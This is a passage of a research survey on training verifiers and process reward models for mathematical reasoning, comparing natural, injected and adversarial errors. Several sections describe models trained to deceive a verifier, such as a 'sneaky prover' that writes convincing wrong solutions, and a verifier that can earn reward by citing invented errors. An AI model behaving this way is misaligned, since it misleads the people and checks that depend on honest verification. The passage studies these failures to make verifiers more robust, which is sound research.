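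Trained with the answer key alone, the generator averaged 37.0% on five mathematics benchmarks. Training it with the verifier raised this to 46.1%, and raised its average on four other reasoning benchmarks from 57.6% to 61.1%. The generator trained with the verifier also beat one trained with an ORM and one trained with PRIME. PRIME, an earlier method, also updates its verifier during training, so the lead over PRIME must come from something else, probably the verifier's written reasoning or the use of reinforcement learning to train it.

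A smaller experiment separated the two models' contributions. The task was joining the last letters of the words in a list, so a program could label every step. When the researchers froze the generator, the verifier improved at first but soon levelled off. When they froze the verifier, the generator made no progress for 20 steps and finished below one trained on answers alone. The frozen verifier was inaccurate from the start, so this second result mainly shows that bad feedback is harmful, not that a good verifier goes out of date.

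*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) provides more direct evidence of that. It uses test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on problems without known answers. When the verifier stayed fixed, its combined rate of false acceptances and false rejections rose as the generator improved. Updating both models lowered the rate and gave better results on all five benchmarks.

For finding the first mistake, though, human step labels seem to have helped more than a continual supply of new errors labelled by final answer. The *RL Tango* verifier scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, up from 32.6 for a similar model that was only prompted, but well below the 56.5 of the verifier trained on PRM800K. The PRM800K verifier had a base model more specialised in mathematics, but its training errors were two years older and came from a single fixed generator. *STRIDE* (2026) objects that in joint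 training like *RL Tango*'s, the verifier's step rewards are hard to align with the final outcome, which makes the generator's updates unreliable.

The balance of right and wrong solutions also changes as the generator learns. In *RL Tango*, most of the generator's early solutions were wrong, and the verifier quickly learned to reject everything. To correct this, *RL Tango* weights each solution by one over the square root of the number of solutions in its class. If 90 solutions in 100 are wrong, the wrong ones then have three times the total weight of the right ones, instead of nine times.

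Checking against an answer key prevents many false labels in these systems, but not every task has one. A common substitute is the generator's most frequent answer, but then a mistake counts as correct whenever most samples share it. *CoVerRL* (2026) tries to avoid this "consensus trap" by training one model as both generator and verifier. It reports better reasoning and a verifier that transfers to other kinds of task.

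### Grading proofs and grading the grader

For proofs, Shao and colleagues began with the expert grades described earlier. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a DeepSeek model write and repeatedly refine its proofs, and sent a random sample of the proofs to the experts. The experts gave a 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, a 0.5 to generally sound proofs with minor errors or omitted details, and a 0 to proofs with a fatal error or gap.

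The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to write a list of problems with a proof and then give it a score. If the expert's score was s and the verifier's was s′, the reward was

1 − |s′ − s|,

provided the response had the right format. This leaves a loophole. If a proof deserves 0 because it assumes what it is trying to prove, the verifier can earn full reward by giving it 0 for an error that isn't there. The score is right, but anyone who tries to repair the proof from the criticism will look in the wrong place.

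To close the loophole, experts graded the verifier's criticisms as well. Shao and colleagues used these grades to train a meta-verifier, a model that judges whether the problems named in a criticism exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so an invented error could cancel the reward for a correct score. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the meta-verifier measured this improvement, and its grades were part of the reward, so some of the rise could reflect criticisms that got higher grades without being better.

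*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) gives its meta-verifier experts' annotations of each proof. It instructs the model to compare the verifier's criticisms with those annotations rather than grade the proof again. This task is easier and leaves less room for error, but it requires an expert to annotate every training proof.

Shao and colleagues next trained a generator with the verifier's scores as the main reward. The generator also had to assess its own proof, and this assessment was worth up to 0.24 of a total reward of 1. A generator that wrote a hopeless proof could still earn 0.24 by rating it as hopeless, but would earn nothing if it rated the proof as perfect. The best strategy was to find and fix as many errors as possible before finishing. The errors left in its proofs were therefore likely to be ones it couldn't detect. The verifier would probably have trouble detecting them too, because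 the generator had started from the verifier's weights.

### Taking people out of the labelling

As the errors became subtler, expert grading took longer. Shao and colleagues first helped the experts by running the verifier several times on each proof and showing them the problems it found. They then replaced the experts with the following procedure:

1. Have the verifier write several independent analyses of the proof.
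2. For each analysis that reports a problem, have the meta-verifier assess it several times, and keep it if most assessments confirm the problem.
3. Find the lowest score that any analysis gave. If enough of the analyses with that score survived step 2, use it as the label.
4. If no confirmed problem remains, label the proof 1. Discard unclear cases or send them to an expert.

This procedure supplied all the new labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure.

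Repeated checking helps most with errors that the verifier sometimes catches. The figures below assume that the checks are independent.

| Chance that one check finds the flaw | At least once in 16 checks | At least once in 64 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

The procedure can turn a verifier that catches a flaw one time in ten into a reliable labeller for that flaw. The next verifier can then learn to catch it in one attempt. But if every check misses a flaw, the flawed output gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept that flaw.

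The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Experts assessed these proofs, and those for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the system's own checks. These results are good evidence that the final verifier worked on difficult proofs, but they don't show how much the retraining contributed, because Shao and colleagues didn't compare the final verifier with the one from the first round.

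### A blind spot at the 2026 Olympiad

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, built on this design with NVIDIA's Nemotron models. They trained one model on 414,890 examples, including 236,360 model-written checks of proofs and 52,016 checks of such checks. To keep wrong proofs from dominating, they discarded some of the checks that gave a score of 0. During its search, the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements, eight from each of two models, gave it full marks.

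Official graders awarded the system 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, one above the gold-medal cutoff. The Nemotron verifiers had estimated about 32. The whole excess came from Problems 3 and 6, which the graders gave one point each. A jury of models that took no part in the competition run overestimated the score on the same two problems by about the same amount. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that model-based verifiers miss some of the same errors.

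Two points is a small error, and the verifiers could still rank flawed proofs usefully. When the search continued after the deadline, they preferred a new proof of Problem 6 to the submitted one, and independent mathematicians unofficially gave the new proof four points out of seven. But a developer who used the verifiers' judgements to label the next round's training data would teach the new verifier the same leniency.

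Labels from a source other than a language model could avoid this. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes them from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A model writes each proof in ordinary language together with a formal version, without feedback from Lean, so its natural errors remain. This produced labels for 152,000 steps in 10,634 proofs without human annotation.

Training on these labels raised a 4-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy at labelling steps from 48.2% to 74.7%, compared with 60.3% for the same model trained on PRM800K. The 200 test proofs came with the new dataset, which gives the verifier trained on it an advantage, but that verifier also beat the PRM800K one on three of four outside benchmarks. Lean applies the same checks to proofs from strong and weak models, so those checks needn't become less reliable as the generator improves. The weak point is that the formal and ordinary-language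 versions of a proof may not match. If the model makes a mistake only in the formal version, a sound step in ordinary language can be labelled "wrong". If it silently repairs a gap in the formal version, a flawed step can be labelled "right".

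## Natural errors compared with errors made on purpose

Better labels can't teach a verifier about mistakes that its generator never makes. To get examples of those mistakes, a developer has to produce them on purpose, by altering correct solutions or by training a model to fool the verifier. Both methods take more work than sampling from the generator and can produce errors that no model would make by accident.

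### What each source offers

Natural errors are well suited to training a verifier that will judge a similar generator's attempts to answer correctly. They also have the same style as that generator's correct solutions. But they need to be labeled, and they become scarce as the generator improves.

An injected error is already labeled, and a developer can make one even when the generator rarely fails. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses injected errors as a fallback when labeling steps for a PRM. Its method samples four wrong answers to each question from the model itself. If the model keeps answering correctly, the method alters a correct answer instead, for example by swapping an operator or flipping a sign.

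Adversarial training can reach flaws that are too rare for sampling to find. Suppose the verifier overrates a kind of wrong solution that the generator writes once in a million attempts. Finding one by sampling would take about a million solutions. If reinforcement learning doubled the error's odds at each stage, the error would appear in about half of the samples after 20 stages. Gupta and Joshi point out that nearly all the verifier error rates in their survey were measured on fixed sets of outputs. These rates may understate how many exploitable false acceptances a generator would find during training, though nobody has measured this directly.

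### Training a model to deceive

Kirchner and colleagues came closest to testing natural errors against adversarial ones. They trained one model from the GPT-4 family to play two roles on grade-school problems, a helpful prover and a sneaky prover. Both roles earned reward for solutions that the verifier scored highly, but the helpful prover's solutions had to be correct and the sneaky prover's had to be wrong.

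The round-0 verifier trained only on samples from the base model, so its negative examples were natural errors. Each later verifier started from the same initial weights. The researchers replaced some of the base model's samples with solutions by the helpful and sneaky provers from earlier rounds, but kept the number of solutions per problem constant. Any gain in robustness therefore came from the kind of solutions, not their number.

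The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. An early one contained several blunders in a row, including 45 + 90 = 110 and 3 × 60 = 150. A later one calculated the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It added the areas correctly but gave 1150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it arrived at four gallons instead of three, and at $100 for each of the two roommates instead of $75. When GPT-4 graded small portions of the sneaky solutions, the average grade rose over the rounds while the lowest stayed very low, which suggests that the flaws became confined to fewer places.

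To test the verifiers, the researchers trained three attackers that didn't share weights with a helpful prover. One was trained with the same reward as the sneaky prover, another with a different reward for being wrong and convincing, and the third with a reward only for a high score. The results depended on the verifier's size, measured by its pretraining compute relative to the prover's.

| Verifier's relative size | What happened over the rounds |
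|---|---|
| 0.01% | Training was unstable and produced weak provers |
| 0.1% | Two of the three attacks kept finding exploits until round 4 |
| 1% | No attack found an exploit after round 0, within 8,000 training steps |
| 100% | The verifier did not become more robust |

The result for the 1% verifier is the best evidence that training on adversarial errors helps beyond training on unselected natural ones. Attackers fooled the verifier trained only on natural errors, but failed against its successors with the same training budget. The successors were also more robust to two kinds of attack they hadn't been trained against.

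The failures at the extremes are harder to interpret. A very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions at all, while a prover the same size as the verifier may easily predict the verifier's mistakes. But Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mixture of old and new solutions only for the 0.1% verifier, so other mixtures might have worked better at the other sizes.

The verifiers also improved at choosing the best solution from pools that were half right and half wrong. But each round's verifier judged solutions by that round's helpful prover, and those solutions had become easier to check, so the test doesn't show that adversarial training made the verifier better at catching a fixed set of natural errors.

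Kirchner and colleagues also proved that this kind of game can, in principle, produce a sound verifier. Suppose the verifier makes no mistakes against a sneaky prover that always finds its best available solution. If the verifier gave any wrong solution a score above 0, the prover would do better by switching to that solution, and the verifier would then make a mistake. This contradicts the assumption, so the verifier must be sound. Training on natural errors offers no similar guarantee, because nothing pushes an ordinary generator towards the solutions that the verifier gets wrong. But the proof assumes a prover that can produce any solution at all, and a real model trained with reinforcement learning may never find its best response.

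### When style gives the answer away

Adversarial training can fail if sneaky and helpful solutions differ in style. Suppose 95% of sneaky solutions are wrong and 90% of helpful ones are right. A verifier that recognises the two styles can then label 92.5% of an equal mixture correctly without checking any mathematics. It would be useless against a deceiver who copied the helpful style.

This seems to have happened with one of the reward schemes that Kirchner and colleagues tried. The scheme gave the sneaky prover the verifier's score for any wrong solution and a fixed penalty of −2 for any correct one. The prover quickly learned to give wrong solutions but was slow to learn how to make them convincing. Over the rounds, the number of steps it needed to fool the verifier fell and then rose.

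The more successful scheme put convincingness first. It gave −1 to any solution that scored below its batch average, whether right or wrong. A sneaky solution above the average earned the amount by which it exceeded the average if it was wrong, and lost that amount if it was correct. A correct solution 0.5 above the average therefore got −0.5, which was still better than the −1 for a wrong solution below the average. This discouraged the sneaky prover from drifting into an obviously different style.

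To measure the difference in style, the researchers trained a very small model to tell sneaky solutions from helpful ones. Under the successful scheme, it separated them almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little better than guessing in the last. Under the other scheme, they stayed easy to separate throughout. Natural errors largely avoid this difference in style, because the correct and incorrect solutions don't come from models playing two different roles.

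The evidence on whether the sneaky solutions also fool people is weak. In the ten-person pilot that also tested iterative goodharting, people judged them less accurately in later rounds, but because the judges saw the rounds in order, fatigue could explain the decline. In a better study, 75 people made nearly 16,000 judgements, with 45 seconds per solution and a limit of four hours' work each. Their accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose over the rounds, but the study didn't include the sneaky prover's solutions.

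### The missing control

Three differences from the round-0 verifier could each have made the later verifiers more robust. Their negative examples included more convincing errors, a model trained to deceive had written many of those errors, and many of their correct examples came from the helpful prover.

Much of the gain could come simply from the errors being convincing. Lightman and colleagues made their labelled data about 2.6 times as efficient by selecting natural errors that a verifier scored highly. Kirchner and colleagues didn't train a verifier on natural errors selected this way, so their experiment can't show whether a sneaky prover is worth the extra training.

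A control could follow these steps:

1. Sample the base model heavily on each problem.
2. Keep the wrong solutions that the round-0 verifier scores highest.
3. Put them into the training data in place of the sneaky prover's wrong solutions, and leave everything else unchanged.
4. Train the new verifier from the same initial weights and run the same attacks on it.

If this verifier resisted the attacks nearly as well, developers could get most of the benefit by sampling more. Otherwise, the gap would show how much the search for exploits adds. Iterative goodharting doesn't provide this comparison because it also trains the generator on the verifier's scores.

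### Rewriting correct steps

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) combines injection with adversarial training to produce an adversarially trained PRM, or APRM. The generator rewrites correct steps from reference solutions to MATH problems rather than solving the problems itself. The generator's reward is 1 if the new step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the PRM rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM gets a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each mistake. Half of the PRM's training examples are reference steps, and the other half are errors by current and earlier versions of the generator.

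Juneja and colleagues compared APRM with PRMs they trained on fixed datasets, using the same 8-billion-parameter base model. One used data in the style of PRM800K, and another used the *Math-Shepherd* method. The strongest was ReST-MCTS, which builds its training data by tree search over a model's own solutions. Each PRM guided four solvers, which sampled up to five candidates for each step. The averages below are recalculated from the paper's scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

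| Solver | PRM800K style | *Math-Shepherd* | ReST-MCTS | APRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.8% | 76.7% | 80.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 66.0% | 68.6% | 80.3% | 83.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 60.0% | 63.5% | 79.9% | 81.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.1% | 47.3% | 51.0% | 52.9% |
| Average | 62.0% | 64.0% | 73.0% | 75.3% |

APRM beat ReST-MCTS by an average of 2.3 points. The paper reports 3.4, but several of its printed averages don't match the scores beside them. For Gemma-3-27B, it prints 72.6 for ReST-MCTS and 85.2 for APRM, but the five ReST-MCTS scores average 79.9 and the APRM scores average 81.8. The incorrect ReST-MCTS average also supports the paper's claim that PRMs trained on fixed data can become harmful with larger solvers. The paper puts ReST-MCTS 7.6 points below Tree of Thoughts, a prompting method, on this solver, but the individual scores put it about 2 points above.

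APRM's lead over the PRM800K-style verifier is much larger, at 13.3 points. But ReST-MCTS, which learned from natural errors without an adversary, beat the same verifier by 11 points. Nearly all of that verifier's scores are whole or half numbers, unlike APRM's, so they may be approximate.

The closest comparison to the missing control is in two rows labelled "Hard Neg.", presumably for a PRM trained on hard negative examples. APRM scored 3.3 points higher with GPT-OSS-120B and 5.6 points higher with Gemma-3-27B. But the paper doesn't explain where those negatives came from or how they were chosen, so the result can't show whether selected natural errors would work as well.

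Adversarial training doesn't always beat fixed data. Juneja and colleagues adapted another adversarial method, which trains a generator to find solutions on which two reward models disagree. A PRM trained this way scored 76.1% with GPT-OSS-120B and 59.9% with Gemma-3-27B, well below ReST-MCTS on both.

APRM also worked better as a reward. Gemma-3-12B reached 86.8% on MATH problems after training with APRM, compared with 83.0% with the ReST-MCTS PRM and 80.0% with answer checking alone. But the runs with PRMs also included a reward for the correct final answer, so they don't show whether a generator trained on APRM's score alone would learn to exploit it.

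### Errors that the adversary didn't make

A program labels APRM's training steps by comparing each rewritten step with the original. The two must be similar but not identical, scoring between 0.5 and 0.9 on a measure of how similar their wording is, and the rewrite can change only a limited share of the text. Further checks cover the algebra, numbers, units and conditions of theorems.

This rule has two weaknesses. First, a step can differ from the original and still be correct. If the original is 5x = 100 and the generator writes x = 20, the equations differ but both are correct. Second, the similarity limits favour local errors over mistakes of approach, because a solution that misreads the problem from the start is rarely a small edit of the correct one.

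The examples suggest that the generator did learn subtler errors. One problem asks for the chance of rolling a 2 on the second roll of a die whose faces change after the first. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it found the correct chance for each case, 2/6 and 1/6, but weighted them equally although one case is twice as likely as the other, and so got 1/4 instead of 2/9. The later incorrect step is much longer than the only original step shown, so it seems to break the limit on how much a rewrite can change, unless the generator was rewriting a different step.

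APRM still missed some errors that real solvers made. It accepted solutions that used a theorem without checking its conditions. In one, GPT-OSS-120B used the alternating series test to decide whether the sum of (−1)^⌊√n⌋/√n converges, where ⌊√n⌋ is the square root of n rounded down. The test requires each term to have the opposite sign from the one before, but the signs in this sum change only after progressively longer runs of terms. In another, the solver applied Jensen's inequality to a function that isn't concave over the whole of the required range.

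Juneja and colleagues suspect that their adversarial generator was poor at producing errors of this kind, perhaps because it was too small. If so, the PRM's blind spot came from the generator's limitations. A stronger solver made the same mistakes naturally, so sampling from it could have supplied the missing examples. But someone would have to label them correctly, and even the paper wrongly says that the series converges conditionally. Each run of terms with the same sign adds up to about 2, so the partial sums keep oscillating and the series diverges.

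### Injecting errors by rule

Shen, Yin and colleagues (2021) found in *Generate & Rank*, before the GSM8K verifiers appeared, that natural and injected errors together can work better than natural errors alone. Their model writes an arithmetic expression for a word problem, and a ranker that shares its weights chooses among ten candidates. For example, if 12 workers finish a project in 25 days, the number needed to finish it in 20 days is 25 × 12/20 = 15.

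Some of the ranker's negative examples were the generator's own wrong expressions. Others came from randomly adding, replacing, removing or swapping parts of the correct expression. Changing the multiplication to addition, for example, gives (25 + 12)/20, or 1.85 workers. A ranker could reject that answer just because it is implausible, without learning how to set up the problem.

| Source of the ranker's examples | Refreshed every epoch | Not refreshed |
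|---|---|---|
| Generator's samples | 84.2% | 83.2% |
| Generator's samples and altered expressions | 85.4% | 83.1% |

Altered expressions added 1.2 points to accuracy on Math23K, a Chinese set of word problems, but only when Shen and colleagues produced new examples every epoch. They suspect that the ranker tended to memorise examples that stayed the same. They conclude that some altered expressions contained useful mistakes that the generator's samples didn't cover. Altered expressions alone gave poor results, which they attribute to the difference between these errors and the candidates the ranker judges in use.

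An injected error can also be easy to spot because later steps may contradict it. If someone changes x = 20 to x = 25 in the Jeff and Brad solution but leaves the last line as 4 × 20 = 80, the last line no longer matches the value of x. A verifier can learn to detect this mismatch without checking the division.

In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) avoid this by recomputing every step after the error. They start with a chain of logical deductions that a symbolic prover has verified, corrupt one step, and have the prover work out the later steps as if the false conclusion were true. They check that the false conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. Finally, they translate the correct and corrupted chains into ordinary language with the same names and background. This gives a natural-looking pair of solutions and the exact position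 of the first mistake, without human labelling.

PRMs trained on this data improved best-of-eight selection on seven logic benchmarks. With Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy rose from 52.8% to 59.1%, and with Qwen-2.5-7B it rose from 56.7% to 61.5%. The best alternatives tested, trained on other process data, were slightly behind at 57.5% and 61.0%.

Transfer to natural mathematical errors was weak. On ProcessBench, the Llama model's average score rose from 4.1 to 10.0 after training on 5,000 examples and to 19.2 after 20,000. The verifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. Its base model was specialised in mathematics, and its training data covered the same subject as the test, so injecting errors can't explain the whole gap. Chi and Wang also acknowledge that their templates limit the variety of errors.

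### Bugs inserted by people

People can insert more realistic errors than a rule can. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also had to check that a model had missed the bug at least once in three attempts, although the researchers didn't strictly enforce this. The bugs were therefore chosen partly for being convincing.

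The researchers used this code to train CriticGPT, which comments on problems in a program instead of scoring it. Contractors ranked several critiques of the same code, a reward model learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to earn high rewards.

For inserted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The natural bugs came from programs that a contractor had already rated poorly and criticised for a clear fault. For these programs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time. The human critics were harder to beat on natural bugs because those bugs were easier for people to spot, since someone had already found each one. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that CriticGPT was worse at finding natural bugs.

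An ablation gives stronger evidence for inserting bugs. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, according to automatic grading by GPT-4, so in this experiment inserted bugs were better training data even for a test on natural ones.

The reason may have more to do with labelling than with the errors. When contractors knew about a specific bug, they could check whether each critique mentioned it, and they agreed more often about which critique was better. McAleese and colleagues suspect that disagreement over unmodified code produced a worse reward model. They didn't train a critic on natural bugs with equally clear descriptions, which might have worked as well or better.

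Training mostly on inserted bugs left gaps. CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. In another experiment, the researchers sampled many solutions to hard competition problems to get pairs of one that passed the tests and one that failed. An early critic did not significantly help people choose the right one, because it couldn't spot the bugs in the failed solutions. Those bugs were natural errors that remained after heavy sampling and were hard for people to detect, much like the errors that best-of-N can select.

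But the critic did find errors outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training examples that a person had rated flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When it reported a problem, reviewers agreed 24% of the time that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second person rated only 6% of the answers rated flawless that poorly. The comparison favours the critic, because reviewers looked only at answers it had flagged, but it shows that training a critic mostly on inserted bugs can help it find natural errors in other subjects.

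### Matching the errors without learning to catch them

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* tested whether injected errors can teach self-correction if they closely match natural ones. The researchers trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. After each injected mistake, the training text contained an admission of error followed by the correct step. The models learned to write both, but the researchers excluded the mistake from the loss.

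The researchers used rules to inject mistakes, after early attempts with language models often produced errors that were implausible or that the model's own text flagged as errors. To check the rules for multiplication, they collected real mistakes by models trained only on correct solutions. For each real mistake, they sampled 10,000 injected errors for the same step. In 95 to 99% of cases, at least one sample matched the real mistake exactly.

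Despite this coverage, the models were much worse at recognising real mistakes than injected ones.

| Model and task | Injected mistakes recognised | Real mistakes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The Qwen model corrected 99% of injected multiplication mistakes but only 40% of naturally occurring ones. It sometimes flagged an error and then repeated it.

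One possible explanation is that the models learned to flag steps to which they assign low probability. A random change to a correct step usually produces such a step. A model's own mistake usually has high probability, so the same test would miss it. Injecting the right kinds of errors at random steps wouldn't solve this problem, because the model makes its real mistakes where it assigns them high probability.

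Matching injected errors more closely to real ones may still help. The injection rules had more than a 15% chance of producing the exact real mistake in about 70% of Qwen's multiplication examples, but in only about 30% of Gemma's. Qwen also detected far more of its real mistakes than Gemma did. With only two models, the difference could have other causes, including Qwen's specialised mathematical training.

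Correction is a separate skill from verification, so the models' failure to fix mistakes is weak evidence about verifiers. The drop in recognition is more relevant, but a verifier has an easier task in some respects. A developer asks it to judge every step, whereas these models had to interrupt their own work to report an error. A verifier can also come from a different model family, which makes it less likely to accept the generator's mistakes. The models in this experiment were also very small, so some may have been unable to check the arithmetic reliably.

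The experiment also didn't train a model on labelled natural errors in the same way, so it can't show that those would have worked better. Injected errors can be part of a verifier's training without such a collapse. The test-writing model that Mohsin and colleagues trained partly on injected bugs also got better at rejecting natural errors from independent generators. Its training included natural errors too, so it's unclear how much of that gain came from the injected bugs.
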